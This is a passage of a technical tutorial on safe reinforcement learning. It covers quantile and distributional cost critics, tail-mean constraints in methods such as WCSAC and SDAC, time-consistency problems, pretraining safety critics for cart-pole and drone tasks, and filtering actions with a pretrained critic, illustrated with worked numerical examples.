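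This asymmetry is what produces a quantile. Each outcome above the atom pushes it up with strength $\tau$, and each outcome below pushes it down with strength $1-\tau$, however far away the outcome is. For a continuous distribution, the pushes balance when

$$\tau\,P(z > \theta) = (1-\tau)\,P(z < \theta), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P(z<\theta) = \tau$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, the atom converges to the value that 95% of outcomes fall below, and at $\tau = 0.5$ it converges to the median. A squared-error loss would instead push the estimate in proportion to its distance from each outcome, so it would converge to the mean.

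The agent doesn't have to wait for the end of an episode to get these outcomes. As with an ordinary critic, it builds targets from its own estimates for the next state:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \rho_{\tau_i}\big(c + \gamma\,\theta_j(s',a') - \theta_i(s,a)\big)$$

For steps to safety, $c$ is 1 and, without a discount, the next state's ten atoms become targets of 13, 15, 16 and so on up to 97. If the same action sometimes leads to a worse state, the targets from both states mix, and the upper atoms move towards the worse state's targets. With a discount below 1, repeated exact updates converge to a single set of atoms, by a contraction argument similar to the one for discounted reachability.

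The slope of the loss jumps when an error changes sign, so Dabney and colleagues also tried a smoothed version that is quadratic for small errors. On a set of Atari games, it raised the median score by 33 per cent over the earlier distributional method. Their agent still chose actions by the mean, so this was evidence that it learned better, not that it acted more cautiously. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, warn that the smoothing may bias a safety critic's estimated cost distribution, especially when the quadratic region is wide.

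The loss also makes the top atom insensitive to how bad outcomes beyond it are, because the push on an atom doesn't depend on its distance from the target. Suppose one recovery in a hundred takes 10,000 steps. The true mean of the worst tenth is then at least 1,000, but the atom at 0.95 can stay at 96. With $N$ atoms, a disaster rarer than $1/(2N)$ lies beyond the top atom. This threshold is 5 per cent for ten atoms and about 1.6 per cent for the 32 that Tetteh and Fleming use in one of their experiments. A designer who cares about failures that happen once in a thousand attempts needs more than 500 atoms, or a separate critic for the probability of failure.

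### Putting the tail mean into the constraint

The best-known safety method of this kind is worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) introduced in *WCSAC* and extended a year later. The same group went on to develop the guide policies mentioned earlier. WCSAC starts from the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic and replaces the expected cost with the tail mean $\Gamma_\alpha(s,a)$ in two places. The policy maximises

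$$Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,\Gamma_\alpha(s,a)$$

plus a bonus for randomness, and the multiplier $\lambda$ responds to $\Gamma_\alpha$ instead of the mean cost. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the original method back.

The first version of WCSAC assumes that future cost follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. One network learns its mean $Q_c$ and another its variance $V_c$, and the tail mean follows from a formula:

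$$\Gamma_\alpha(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_c(s,a)}$$

Here $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For the worst tenth, the formula adds 1.755 standard deviations to the mean. The ten recovery times above have a standard deviation of 24.2, so we can compare the formula with the atoms.

| Worst fraction | Tail mean from the ten atoms | Gaussian estimate |
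|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 | 72.4 |
| 30% | 58.3 | 58.0 |
| 50% | 44.4 | 49.3 |
| 100% | 30 | 30 |

The Gaussian estimate is close for the worst 30% of outcomes and too high for the worst 50%, but it is a quarter too low for the worst 10%, where accuracy matters most. A Gaussian describes outcomes poorly when a few recoveries are very long.

The second version of WCSAC therefore uses quantile regression. Its network takes a cumulative probability and returns the cost at that point in the distribution, so it doesn't need a fixed set of atoms. To estimate the tail mean, the agent draws several probabilities between $1-\alpha$ and 1 and averages the corresponding costs.

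Yang and colleagues compared the two versions in a toy problem about training spies. On each mission, a spy chooses how much risk to take. More risk brings more information but leaves more traces, which count as the cost. In one variant, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is close to Gaussian. In the other, spies who gather too little information retire after five missions, which splits the costs into two clusters. The cost budgets were 25 and 15. Yang and colleagues ran each trained policy for 10,000 episodes.

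With a limit on the worst tenth of outcomes, both versions stayed within budget in the first variant, but the Gaussian version exceeded it in the second. Across five training runs at each setting in the second variant, the Gaussian version was safe only for $\alpha$ between 0.7 and 1, and it became less safe as the designer lowered $\alpha$ to ask for more caution. The quantile version was safe at every setting, though it became more conservative and earned less reward as $\alpha$ fell.

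Truncated quantile critics (TQC) instead use the same atoms to reduce overestimation of returns (*Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, 2020). A policy is trained to choose the actions with the highest estimated returns, and these are often actions that the critic has overestimated. TQC trains several quantile critics, pools and sorts all their atoms for the next state, and discards the highest before forming the target. With three critics of ten atoms each, it might keep the lowest 24 of 30. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the best number to discard differs between environments and that the results depend on it.

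TQC has no cost function and no constraint. To use it for safety, a designer has to reverse the truncation and discard the lowest atoms of the cost distribution, because a policy that minimises cost favours actions whose danger the critic has underestimated. Discarding the highest atoms would remove the disasters from the estimate. Truncation also differs from taking a tail mean at the end, because TQC truncates every target and the caution accumulates from step to step.

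*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) proposed the safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC). SDAC calculates a mean and a standard deviation from the atoms of its quantile critics and combines them with the same formula as Gaussian WCSAC, rather than averaging the upper atoms. Its constraint applies to the distribution of costs from the start of an episode, whereas WCSAC checks each state in its replay data.

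SDAC also has no Lagrange multiplier. It looks for the best policy that satisfies the constraints within a *trust region*, a limit on how far one update may change the policy. If no such policy exists, it takes a step that reduces all the constraint violations together. Its critics learn from a blend of one-step and multi-step targets, since one-step targets carry over too much of a critic's existing error. Chen and colleagues later used multi-step targets for reachability critics for a similar reason.

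The formula can score one policy as worse than another even though its cost is never higher. Suppose policy A always has a cost of 10, while policy B has a cost of 10 nine times out of ten and zero the tenth time. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the formula scores A at 10 and B at $9 + 1.27 \times 3 = 12.8$, because B is less predictable. The tail mean is 10 for both. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may reduce uncertainty rather than risk, and say that a true tail-mean constraint made training less stable in earlier experiments.

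SDAC was tested in four Safety Gym tasks, in which a simple robot or a car had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Each method was trained with five random seeds, and an episode counted as a violation if its total cost exceeded the limit. With $\alpha = 0.25$, SDAC met the constraint in all four tasks, and on average it had 1.78 times fewer violations than the second-best method. Its reward was in the middle or upper part of the range.

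That figure compares whole algorithms, so it can't show how much the distributional critic contributed. In a more informative test, giving longer targets more weight in the critic reduced violations in one task but also lowered reward. SDAC needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the next-best method to satisfy three constraints on walking robots, but those runs used $\alpha = 1$, so they did not test tail risk. Kim and colleagues found that changing $\alpha$ made little difference to WCSAC's costs in Safety Gym. They attribute this to WCSAC's constraint, which averages the tail means of many states instead of taking the tail mean of the whole episode's cost.

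### Measuring the tail after training

A method can penalise its own estimate of tail costs and still produce a policy whose actual tail costs are dangerously high. Published results often can't show this because they usually give mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail directly by running each trained policy for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps and averaging the ten highest costs. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is within the budget of 25.

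None of the five standard mean-cost algorithms produced a tail-safe policy in any of the three navigation tasks. The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In the easiest task, constrained policy optimization had a mean cost of 19, which would pass the usual test, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also made hardly any progress on the task.

Tail-aware training did not solve the problem. In the easiest task, Tetteh and Fleming tried 32-quantile cost critics, multipliers that responded to the worst recent episodes, and two other kinds of constraint. As each method penalised cost more heavily, the return fell towards zero, while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. In a button-pressing task, quantile critics and tail-driven multipliers left that cost between 200 and 420. This may be because the hazards lie where the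 robot has to go, so a penalty that makes it avoid them also makes it abandon the task.

The results were better for simulated robots that must run without exceeding a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, combines quantile cost critics with optimistic exploration. They compared it with their own implementation of Gaussian WCSAC and with the ordinary Lagrangian method. The table gives the return, followed by the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

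| Robot | OQ-SAC | Gaussian WCSAC | Lagrangian soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 2,756 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | −683 / 4.5 | 2,909 / 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 481 / 34.3 | 1,273 / 6.8 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,016 / 179.8 | 1,164 / 97 |

WCSAC had a worse tail cost than the ordinary method on two of the four robots, even though, unlike the ordinary method, it penalised tail cost. On the Ant, its tail cost was safe, but the robot earned a negative return. The comparison isn't entirely fair to WCSAC, because Tetteh and Fleming fixed its multiplier at 5, whereas the original WCSAC adjusts it during training.

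An ablation casts more doubt on the tail penalty. Tetteh and Fleming replaced it in OQ-SAC with a penalty on the mean of all 16 quantiles. Every resulting policy was still tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the only two robots they tested this way. The ordinary Lagrangian method also became tail-safe on both robots when they trained it with a mean budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25, though they used only one seed. So a stricter limit on the mean can sometimes control the tail without a distributional critic.

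Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can often finish an episode both safely and with a high return. This fits their data, but some other difference between running and navigation tasks could be responsible, because at least one method controlled the tail in each running task and none did in any navigation task. Most of their results use only three seeds. The earlier Safety Gym results for SDAC do not contradict theirs, because Kim and colleagues reported average cost rates and the number of violations, not the size of the worst violations.

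### Randomness in the world and ignorance in the critic

The spread of a critic's atoms describes randomness in the world, such as a gust of wind or a wheel that sometimes slips, and in the policy's own actions. This randomness is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. The spread doesn't measure *epistemic* uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Dabney and colleagues point this out about their own method.

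This difference matters for transfer. Suppose the cart trained only near the centre of its track, and the new task starts it near one end. The critic has no data there, but its network still produces ten numbers, and they may all lie between 12 and 25 steps even if the cart is certain to run off the track. Taking the worst tenth gives 25, which is just as wrong as the mean because both come from the same wrong distribution.

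The common remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of critics trained from different random starting weights. Their estimates tend to be similar where they have plenty of data and to differ where they are extrapolating. Suppose three critics estimate the worst tenth at 94, 96 and 101 steps in one state, and at 40, 96 and 210 in another. The means, 97 and 115, are fairly close, but the standard deviations are about 3 and 71.

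How the agent should use this disagreement depends on the phase. When OQ-SAC collects data, it subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean estimate of danger, so that it explores actions whose danger is uncertain. With a multiple of one, the first state scores 94 and the second 45, so the agent prefers the less familiar second state. This makes sense in pretraining, where failure is tolerable. In the new task, a cautious agent would add the standard deviation, which gives the first state 100 and the second 186, and would avoid the second.

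Agreement between critics is only limited evidence that they are right, because they usually share the same network design and data and can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. TQC also trains several critics, but it sorts all their atoms together, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. A high atom may come from a rare event that every critic predicts or from one critic's error, and the truncation treats both the same way.

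Inaccurate risk estimates can weaken the constraint during training too. WCSAC adjusts its multiplier according to the critic's estimate of risk. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if the critic underestimates the tail early on, the penalty stays too small and the agent violates the constraint. According to Tetteh and Fleming, that method instead sets its multiplier from the costs of completed episodes. The multiplier then doesn't depend on the critic's estimate, but it adjusts only after the agent has incurred the costs, which is acceptable in pretraining and much less so afterwards.

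### A plan that looks worse halfway through

If a plan has the lowest expected cost from the start, the rest of it also has the lowest expected cost from any state it may reach along the way. The tail mean lacks this property, so a plan with the best tail mean from the start may no longer have the best one partway through. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) analyses the consequences for distributional critics, and the example below restates one of its counterexamples in terms of costs.

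A delivery robot meets a rough patch on 30 per cent of its trips. It can drive on, with a 30 per cent chance of an accident that carries a penalty of 100, or it can deliberately drop its load, which always carries a penalty of 90. All other trips carry no penalty. The designer wants to minimize the average penalty over the worst fifth of trips.

Before a trip begins, driving on is the better plan. It leads to an accident on 9 per cent of trips, so the worst fifth of trips have an average cost of $0.09 \times 100 / 0.2 = 45$, compared with 90 for dropping the load. Once the robot reaches the patch, the chance of an accident is 30 per cent, so the worst fifth of outcomes from there all have a cost of 100, and dropping the load now looks better at 90. The physics is the same, but the easy trips that lowered the original average are no longer possible. With a budget of 50, driving on satisfies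 the constraint at the start of the trip but violates it at the patch.

Many distributional methods choose the action with the best tail mean in each state and use that action's atoms in the target for the previous state. Lim and Malik prove that this rule may fail to find either the policy with the best tail mean from the start or the best policy under a measure that applies the tail mean again at each step. This can happen even when the best policy depends only on the current state. In the example, the agent drops the load under this rule, and the average cost of the worst fifth rises from 45 to 90.

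One solution is to give the agent an *augmented state*, which includes a threshold $q$ that keeps track of the costs so far. The threshold starts at the cost that marks the beginning of the worst fifth of outcomes, and after each step with cost $c$ it becomes $(q - c)/\gamma$. The agent then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost above the threshold. Under the plan to drive on, 91 per cent of trips have zero cost, so the threshold starts at 0 and is still 0 at the patch. There, the expected cost above the threshold is 30 for driving on and 90 for dropping the load, so the robot keeps to its plan.

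The method needs more data, because the agent may have to experience the same transition under many thresholds. The right starting threshold also depends on the policy, so the method has to update both in turn. A safety policy that takes over in the middle of an episode would need the threshold as an input, along with the robot's physical state.

Lim and Malik need less data because they learn one distribution for each state and action and use the threshold only to choose between actions. They show that this reproduces the optimal policy if the learned distributions are correct and there is a single best policy that depends only on the current state. They leave open whether learning always converges. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticises the missing proof and adds that errors in the learned distribution also affect the threshold. It proposes another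 method for a wider range of risk measures, with a convergence result.

There is little evidence so far that augmented states make constrained agents safer in practice. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) reports costs similar to WCSAC's in Safety Gym, but with WCSAC set to $\alpha = 0.9$, which makes its cost estimate almost the ordinary mean. Tetteh and Fleming tried the related idea of adding the remaining budget to the state, which was one of the approaches that failed in their navigation task.

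The other main reply is a *nested* risk measure, which takes the tail mean at every step over the tail means of the next:

$$D(s,a) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,c + \gamma\,D(s',a')\,\big]$$

This measure is consistent over time and fits ordinary step-by-step learning, as *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes, but it is harder to interpret. For the delivery robot, it assigns a cost of 100 to driving on and 90 to dropping the load, so the robot drops the load. It can also be too optimistic. Suppose half of all trips have a 10 per cent chance of costing 100 and the other half always cost 40. The worst fifth of trips averages 55, but the nested measure gives 50. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) discusses other time-consistent alternatives in a study of human decisions.

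The nested measure's bias towards caution may be worth accepting for a safety policy that must take over from any state. However, most benchmarks set a budget on whole episodes, and the nested measure does not directly measure whether a policy meets that budget.

### Whether caution carries over to a new task

The experiments on WCSAC, SDAC and OQ-SAC all tested each policy on the task it was trained on. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in one navigation task, and the cost of the worst tenth rose from 41 with one hazard to 397 with sixteen. But they trained a new policy for each number, with a single seed, so the result shows how difficult each version was, not whether caution learned in one carried over to another.

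Limiting the tail mean in the source task should bring some benefit after transfer, because it also limits the mean in a range of target tasks. The tail mean over the worst fraction $\alpha$ is the highest mean that reweighting the outcomes can produce if no outcome becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. With the ten recovery times and $\alpha = 0.3$, the worst reweighting puts all the probability on 31, 48 and 96, which gives a mean of 58.3. So if a target task makes no outcome more than 3.3 times as likely under the same policy, its mean recovery time can't exceed 58.3 steps.

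This protection is useful when the starting states change. Suppose the cart began near the end of the track in one pretraining episode out of 20, but does so in one out of four in the new task. Those episodes are now five times as likely and the others are less likely, so the mean cost in the new task is at most the average over the worst fifth of pretraining episodes. The designer may not know this ratio until after pretraining. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) makes $\alpha$ an input to the policy and the critic, so a user can wait until after training to choose how cautious the policy should be.

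A change in dynamics is harder to cover because it affects every step. If the new physics makes each step of some path only 1 per cent more likely, the path is more than ten times as likely after 232 steps, and a limit on the worst tenth of outcomes no longer covers it. The bound also fails for events that were impossible in the source task, such as hitting a barrier that wasn't there, because reweighting can't raise their probability above zero. Pretraining has to include such events before a critic can estimate how bad they are.

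## Setting up pretraining to cover dangerous states

*Leave no Trace* (2017), a study of agents that learn to reset themselves between trials, observes that an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Critics have the same limitation. The most important decision in designing a pretraining run is therefore which states the agent will experience.

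The designer usually chooses a simulator or a set of recordings first, then the starting states, the training reward, the loss and the length of training. After training, the designer checks the result and freezes the policy, so its weights no longer change.

### One recipe from start to finish

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues pretrained safety policies for the cart and pole and for a simulated Skydio X2 drone, which must stay inside a box of airspace without tilting too far. They used a simulator because it can place the system in any state. Pretraining episodes start throughout the state space, so the policy learns from recoveries that it would rarely need if the pole always began upright. An episode ends at a failure or after 500 steps.

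The training reward is 1 for every step in a set of safe states and 0 elsewhere. For the cart, a state is safe if the cart is within 2.2 units of the centre and its velocity, the pole's lean and the pole's angular velocity are all between −0.05 and 0.05. If the policy needs $T$ steps to reach the safe set and then stays there, its discounted return is $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100 for a cart already in the safe set, 60.5 for one that needs 50 steps and 36.6 for one that needs 100. The return therefore gives the same information as the number of steps to safety. Because the number of steps can mislead on its own, the method also uses reachability critics, trained on a continuous margin like the one given earlier for the cart.

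Pretraining uses an ensemble of five return critics and another of five reachability critics. Each critic has 25 atoms, and all ten train on the same batches. The return critics use the truncation from TQC, dropping the two highest atoms for the cart and none for the drone. A high return means safety here, so dropping the highest atoms already makes the estimate more cautious.

The policy minimises the loss

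$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \bar{Q}(s,a) \;+\; \lambda\,\bar{R}(s,a)\,\big]$$

The first term discourages the policy from becoming too predictable, and the algorithm adjusts the term's weight $\alpha$ automatically. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the tail fraction. $\bar{Q}$ is the average of all 125 atoms of the return critics, and $\bar{R}$ is the same average for the reachability critics. The multiplier $\lambda$ is fixed at 100, which puts the two averages on the same scale, because the return lies between 0 and 100 and the margin lies between −1 and 0 until the system fails. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues also tried varying $\lambda$, but this made training too unstable.

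A fixed multiplier resembles the fixed penalty that Ray and colleagues warned against, but their objection has less force here because there is no task reward for the penalty to compete with. A motionless cart with an upright pole earns the full reward even 2.2 units from the centre, whereas its margin rises from −1 at the centre to −0.08 at that distance. The reachability term therefore discourages the policy from drifting towards the ends of the track.

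Both terms are averages, so this loss gives no extra weight to rare bad outcomes. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use the tail of the distribution only later, to decide when the safety policy should take over. Using averages probably matters little for the cart, whose standard physics are deterministic, but it could matter for a machine operating in gusty wind.

Training begins with 5,000 random actions. After that, the agent performs one update per simulator step, using a batch drawn uniformly from a replay buffer that keeps every transition. Pretraining lasts 2 million steps for the cart and 2.5 million for the drone. To test the reachability term, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues also pretrained with $\lambda = 0$. In the new task, the cart made the fewest mistakes with the term and the drone made the fewest without it, so the term's benefit seems to depend on the system.

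### Why failures disappear from the data

As a policy improves, it fails less often, so new data contain fewer failures. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk. They explain that when the safety critic trains on mostly safe data, it overfits to the current stage of training and becomes worse at predicting failures it used to recognise.

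Suppose the cart fails every 25 steps during the first 100,000 steps of training and every 50,000 steps after that. After 2 million steps, the buffer contains 4,000 early failures and 38 later ones. Two random batches of 256 transitions will contain one failure on average, nearly always from the early policy. If the buffer kept only the latest million transitions, it would contain 20 failures, and one would appear in about every 200 batches. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues keep every transition, which prevents failures from becoming this rare in the batches, but nearly all the sampled failures still come from the early policy.

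The range of actions in the data also narrows. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a safety policy that may never grasp a bag, so its critic is trained on little data about what happens when the robot arm drags the bag along the table. But a policy learning a new task will try such actions, and the critic will have to evaluate them. *CrossSafe* (2026), which trains safety filters for robots with different bodies, keeps the data more varied by switching the filter off in about one in five episodes.

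### Starting near the boundary

Starting episodes in random states helps, but it can waste much of the training. In the earlier example, a point on a line can brake at 0.5 and must keep its position and velocity between −5 and 5. A point moving at speed $v$ towards the limit at 5 can still stop in time if its position is at most $5 - v^2$. If the designer draws starting states uniformly, about 58 per cent of them are lost before the first action. Only about 1 per cent are within 0.1 units of the boundary between viable and lost states, where the next few actions decide the outcome.

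Uniform starts also become less useful as the number of state variables grows. Dividing each of the cart's four variables into ten intervals gives 10,000 combinations, so 2 million steps visit each one 200 times on average. The drone has about 12 variables, three each for position, orientation, velocity and angular velocity. Ten intervals for each would give a trillion combinations, and 2.5 million steps can reach at most one in 400,000 of them.

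One response is to measure which states training has covered and start episodes in those it has rarely visited. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found gaps in the states visited on the cart-pole task even after 600 episodes. Its plots showed that choosing starting states for coverage tended to fill these gaps. *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration* (2021) estimates how densely past training has covered each region and starts the next episode in the sparsest one. But nothing dangerous may be possible in a sparse region, so covering all regions evenly is still an inefficient way to learn about danger.

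Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, instead calculate where the boundary is. A path that barely stays safe touches the limit without crossing it, so when it touches, it must be moving along the limit and not into it. For the point on a line, this means reaching position 5 at speed zero. Running the physics backwards from there under full braking gives other boundary states, such as position 4.75 at speed 0.5, position 4 at speed 1 and position 1 at speed 2.

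Dallas and colleagues use a theorem from optimal control to do the same for a racing car with eight state variables, and add the resulting states to the training data. They report faster convergence and lower failure rates with these samples, both in simulation and on a real car. The method needs equations of motion, so it suits a well-modelled vehicle better than a robot handling soft objects.

*Learning to Nudge* (2026), a study of robots that move through clutter, uses a trained safety function to find the boundary. It selects recorded states whose scores are close to the boundary and restarts the simulator from them. It then applies the actions that the function rates as safest and relabels the states according to what happens. This can correct labels that are too cautious and unsafe states labelled as safe. However, it can miss a dangerous state that the function confidently rates as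 safe, because that state's score is far from the boundary.

### Replaying failures more often

The designer can also keep the same data and change how often the critic trains on each part of it. Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers and draw 80 per cent of each batch from the unsafe one. They label a state unsafe if the robot fails within a fixed number of steps. States further from the failure count for less, because their link to it is less certain.

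They compared their critic with a version of SafeFall, an existing fall predictor, by pushing the robot on flat ground. Their critic predicted failures about 30 steps (0.6 seconds) ahead, compared with 12 steps (0.24 seconds) for SafeFall. It rated 8.0 per cent of unsafe episodes as safe, compared with 16.8 per cent for SafeFall, but gave more false alarms, at 7.4 per cent compared with 1.6 per cent. The two predictors also differ in their labels and loss, and only the new critic uses an ensemble, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra replay contributed.

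Oversampling also distorts the critic's estimates. If 1 per cent of states lead to a failure but such states make up 80 per cent of each batch, a critic that fits its batches perfectly will assign a risk of 80 per cent to a state whose true risk is 1 per cent. The critic may still rank states correctly, but the designer has to recalibrate its scores on data with the natural proportion of failures before comparing them with a risk limit.

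*Replay For Safety* (2021) deliberately introduces a similar distortion by replaying an action's worst outcomes more often than they occur, which lowers the action's estimated value. For example, if an action fails once in 20 attempts and the agent replays each failure four times as often as each success, the action appears to fail 4 times in 23, or about 17 per cent of the time. The paper proves that such a scheme can make an agent prefer a less variable action to one with a higher expected return. However, no replay scheme can add a kind of failure that is missing from the buffer.

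### Varying the physics

Randomised dynamics expose the agent to failures that a single simulator would not produce. Ju and colleagues vary the robot's masses, joints and ground contact. They also add sensor noise and control delays, drop some joint signals, change the starting pose and push the robot.

This randomisation did not make an ordinary policy safe under every disturbance. Ju and colleagues used it to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but without a safety critic. When they added random noise to the policy's actions, its success rate collapsed even at low noise rates, on both flat and uneven ground. Its success fell more gradually as pushes, which were part of its training, became more frequent. Ju and colleagues do not list action noise among their randomisations. This suggests randomisation protects mainly against the kinds of change it includes,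 although the two tests may also have differed in difficulty.

Random draws rarely combine the worst friction with the worst starting speed. An adversary, which searches for the conditions where the current policy does worst, finds such combinations more often, but it may also find conditions that no policy could survive. Suppose an adversary can push the point on a line outwards with a force of 0.2. The point's effective braking drops from 0.5 to 0.3, and the highest speed from which it can stop in time at position 4 drops from 1 to 0.77. The problem is harder, but the agent can still learn from it. If the adversary can push with a force of 0.5, the point cannot slow down at all. Every policy then fails from every outward-moving state, so the agent cannot learn to prefer one action to another.

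*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search to conditions that some policy can probably survive. The classifier that identifies these conditions gives more weight to safe runs than to failed ones, because in a deterministic simulator one safe run proves that its conditions are survivable, but a failed run may only show that the policy was bad.

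The method then draws training conditions from the original distribution, from a second source that favours conditions no policy has yet survived, and from a third that brings back conditions the agent once survived but now handles badly. For difficult starting conditions in simulated tasks, So and colleagues report that their policies stayed safe over at least 50 per cent more of the conditions than those of the best existing method. Their search chooses only the conditions at the start of an episode, such as the car's speed or the grip of the road, so the result is little evidence of safety against an adversary that pushes the agent throughout the episode.

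### Pretraining without a task reward

If the designer doesn't know the new task, pretraining can't include its reward. Yang and colleagues studied what should replace that reward when training their safe guide, or SaGui. The guide controls a simple simulated robot or car among hazards. During pretraining, it receives the safety costs but cannot sense the goals, and it uses the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic to stay within a cost budget. The guide will later help collect the first data in the new task, so it needs to move around as well as stay safe.

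Their first version rewarded the policy only for entropy, or randomness in its choice of actions. The policy was safe but explored only a small area, because random actions tend to cancel out. After 100 steps, a robot that steps left or right at random is typically only about 10 steps from where it started.

Yang and colleagues then added a reward equal to the distance the robot moved in each step. In the two tasks where hazards stayed in the same place, plots of the guide's paths covered a visibly larger area. They also used guides trained with and without this reward to help a new policy learn the simplest task. Data collection was safe with either guide, but the new policy needed fewer interactions to perform well with the guide trained with the reward. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

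The displacement reward doesn't measure whether a place is new, so a robot driving in fast circles would earn as much as one crossing the room. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not explicitly promote exploration, and they leave methods that reward visiting states evenly for future work. The cost constraint can also limit coverage, because a guide that stays well within its budget learns little about what happens beyond it. By contrast, a safety policy that only takes over in emergencies can stand still once it is safe, provided that its training episodes start in enough different dangerous states.

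### Simulators and recorded data

Both of these methods collect their own data in a simulator. The alternative is *offline* data, a fixed set of recordings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains both its safety critic and its recovery policy on such a dataset before the agent begins its task. Recordings from a real machine include its friction, delays and sensor errors, which a simulator only approximates. But a simulator can start an episode in any state and let the agent try actions that nobody has recorded. Starting a real machine in a chosen state requires another controller to steer it there, as the paper on exploring starts points out. This is hard to justify when that state is close to failure.

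Offline data cause the most trouble when they contain no failures. The failure label is then 0 in every state, and the equation for a failure-probability critic becomes $Q_f = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q_f]$. With $\gamma$ below 1, its only solution is zero, so the critic learns that every recorded action is perfectly safe. Recordings of skilled operators, who rarely fail, are likely to have this problem. A continuous margin would at least record near misses, but a near miss doesn't show how much further the pole could have leaned before recovery became impossible.

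Recorded failures are also ambiguous, because a better operator might have recovered from the same state. Zhang and colleagues therefore train their critic to estimate an upper bound on safety. This bound separates viable states from all others, which they call *dead ends*. They report better task performance and fewer violations than other algorithms in continuous control tasks. But the best escape may use an action missing from the recordings. The critic must then extrapolate, and if it overestimates safety, no new experience will correct it during pretraining.

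A simulator also leaves out failures that its designer didn't model. If its wheels never slip, for example, a critic trained in it learns no more about slipping than one trained on recordings without slips. A designer who has both a simulator and recordings can search the recordings for near misses and accidents, reproduce them in the simulator, and start training episodes just before they occur.

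### Warning signs before the policy is frozen

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues conclude that most of their later failures came from insufficient pretraining in some regions of the state space. They list better evaluation of the safety policy as future work. Before freezing a policy, a designer can look for the following signs:

- The critics disagree strongly in states that the new task is likely to include. In a typical failed episode with the cart, the return critics' estimates diverged sharply before the mistake, and the safety policy was already in control when it happened. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for visiting such states during pretraining.
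- Different random seeds give very different results. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues pretrained four cart policies with the same settings and used each in three later training runs. One policy led to no mistakes in any of them, while another led to more than 25. Testing a single pretrained policy would have revealed neither extreme.
- Success is uneven across starting states. A policy that recovers from 98 per cent of random starts may fail every time in the 2 per cent closest to the end of the track. A map of success by position and speed would show this, but an average would not.
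- Recent training data contain almost no failures. The policy may have become safe, or it may no longer be reaching difficult states. Starting some test episodes near the boundary helps to distinguish the two.
- Predicted risk doesn't match what happens. The designer can group test states by their estimated risk, run the policy from each group and count the failures. It is also worth measuring how many steps pass between the first warning and the failure, since a correct prediction may come too late to be useful.
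- The critic rates nearly every state as dangerous. The policy that collected the data may have been too weak to recover from states that a better policy could handle, or the training conditions may have been impossible to survive.
- The estimates are still changing when training ends. If another 100,000 steps would noticeably change the critic's map of safe states, especially far ahead of a failure, it is too early to freeze it.

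## Filtering a new policy's actions with a pretrained critic

The simplest way to use pretraining in a new task is to keep the critic and use it to screen actions. A new policy proposes several actions, and a filter removes those whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. The agent takes one of the remaining actions, or the least risky proposal if none remains. The filter doesn't need the new reward, because the critic's only inputs are a state and an action.

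Srinivasan and colleagues built their 2020 method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), on this rule. Its critic estimates the discounted probability of failure.

### One step of the filter

Suppose the cart is moving right, towards a goal near the end of its track, and the policy samples five pushes. Stronger pushes to the right reach the goal sooner but carry more risk. The filter removes the pushes whose risk is above the limit and keeps the policy's relative preferences among the rest.

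| Push (positive is to the right) | Policy's probability | Estimated risk | Probability with limit 0.05 | Probability with limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 newtons | 10% | 0.02 | 40% | 12% |
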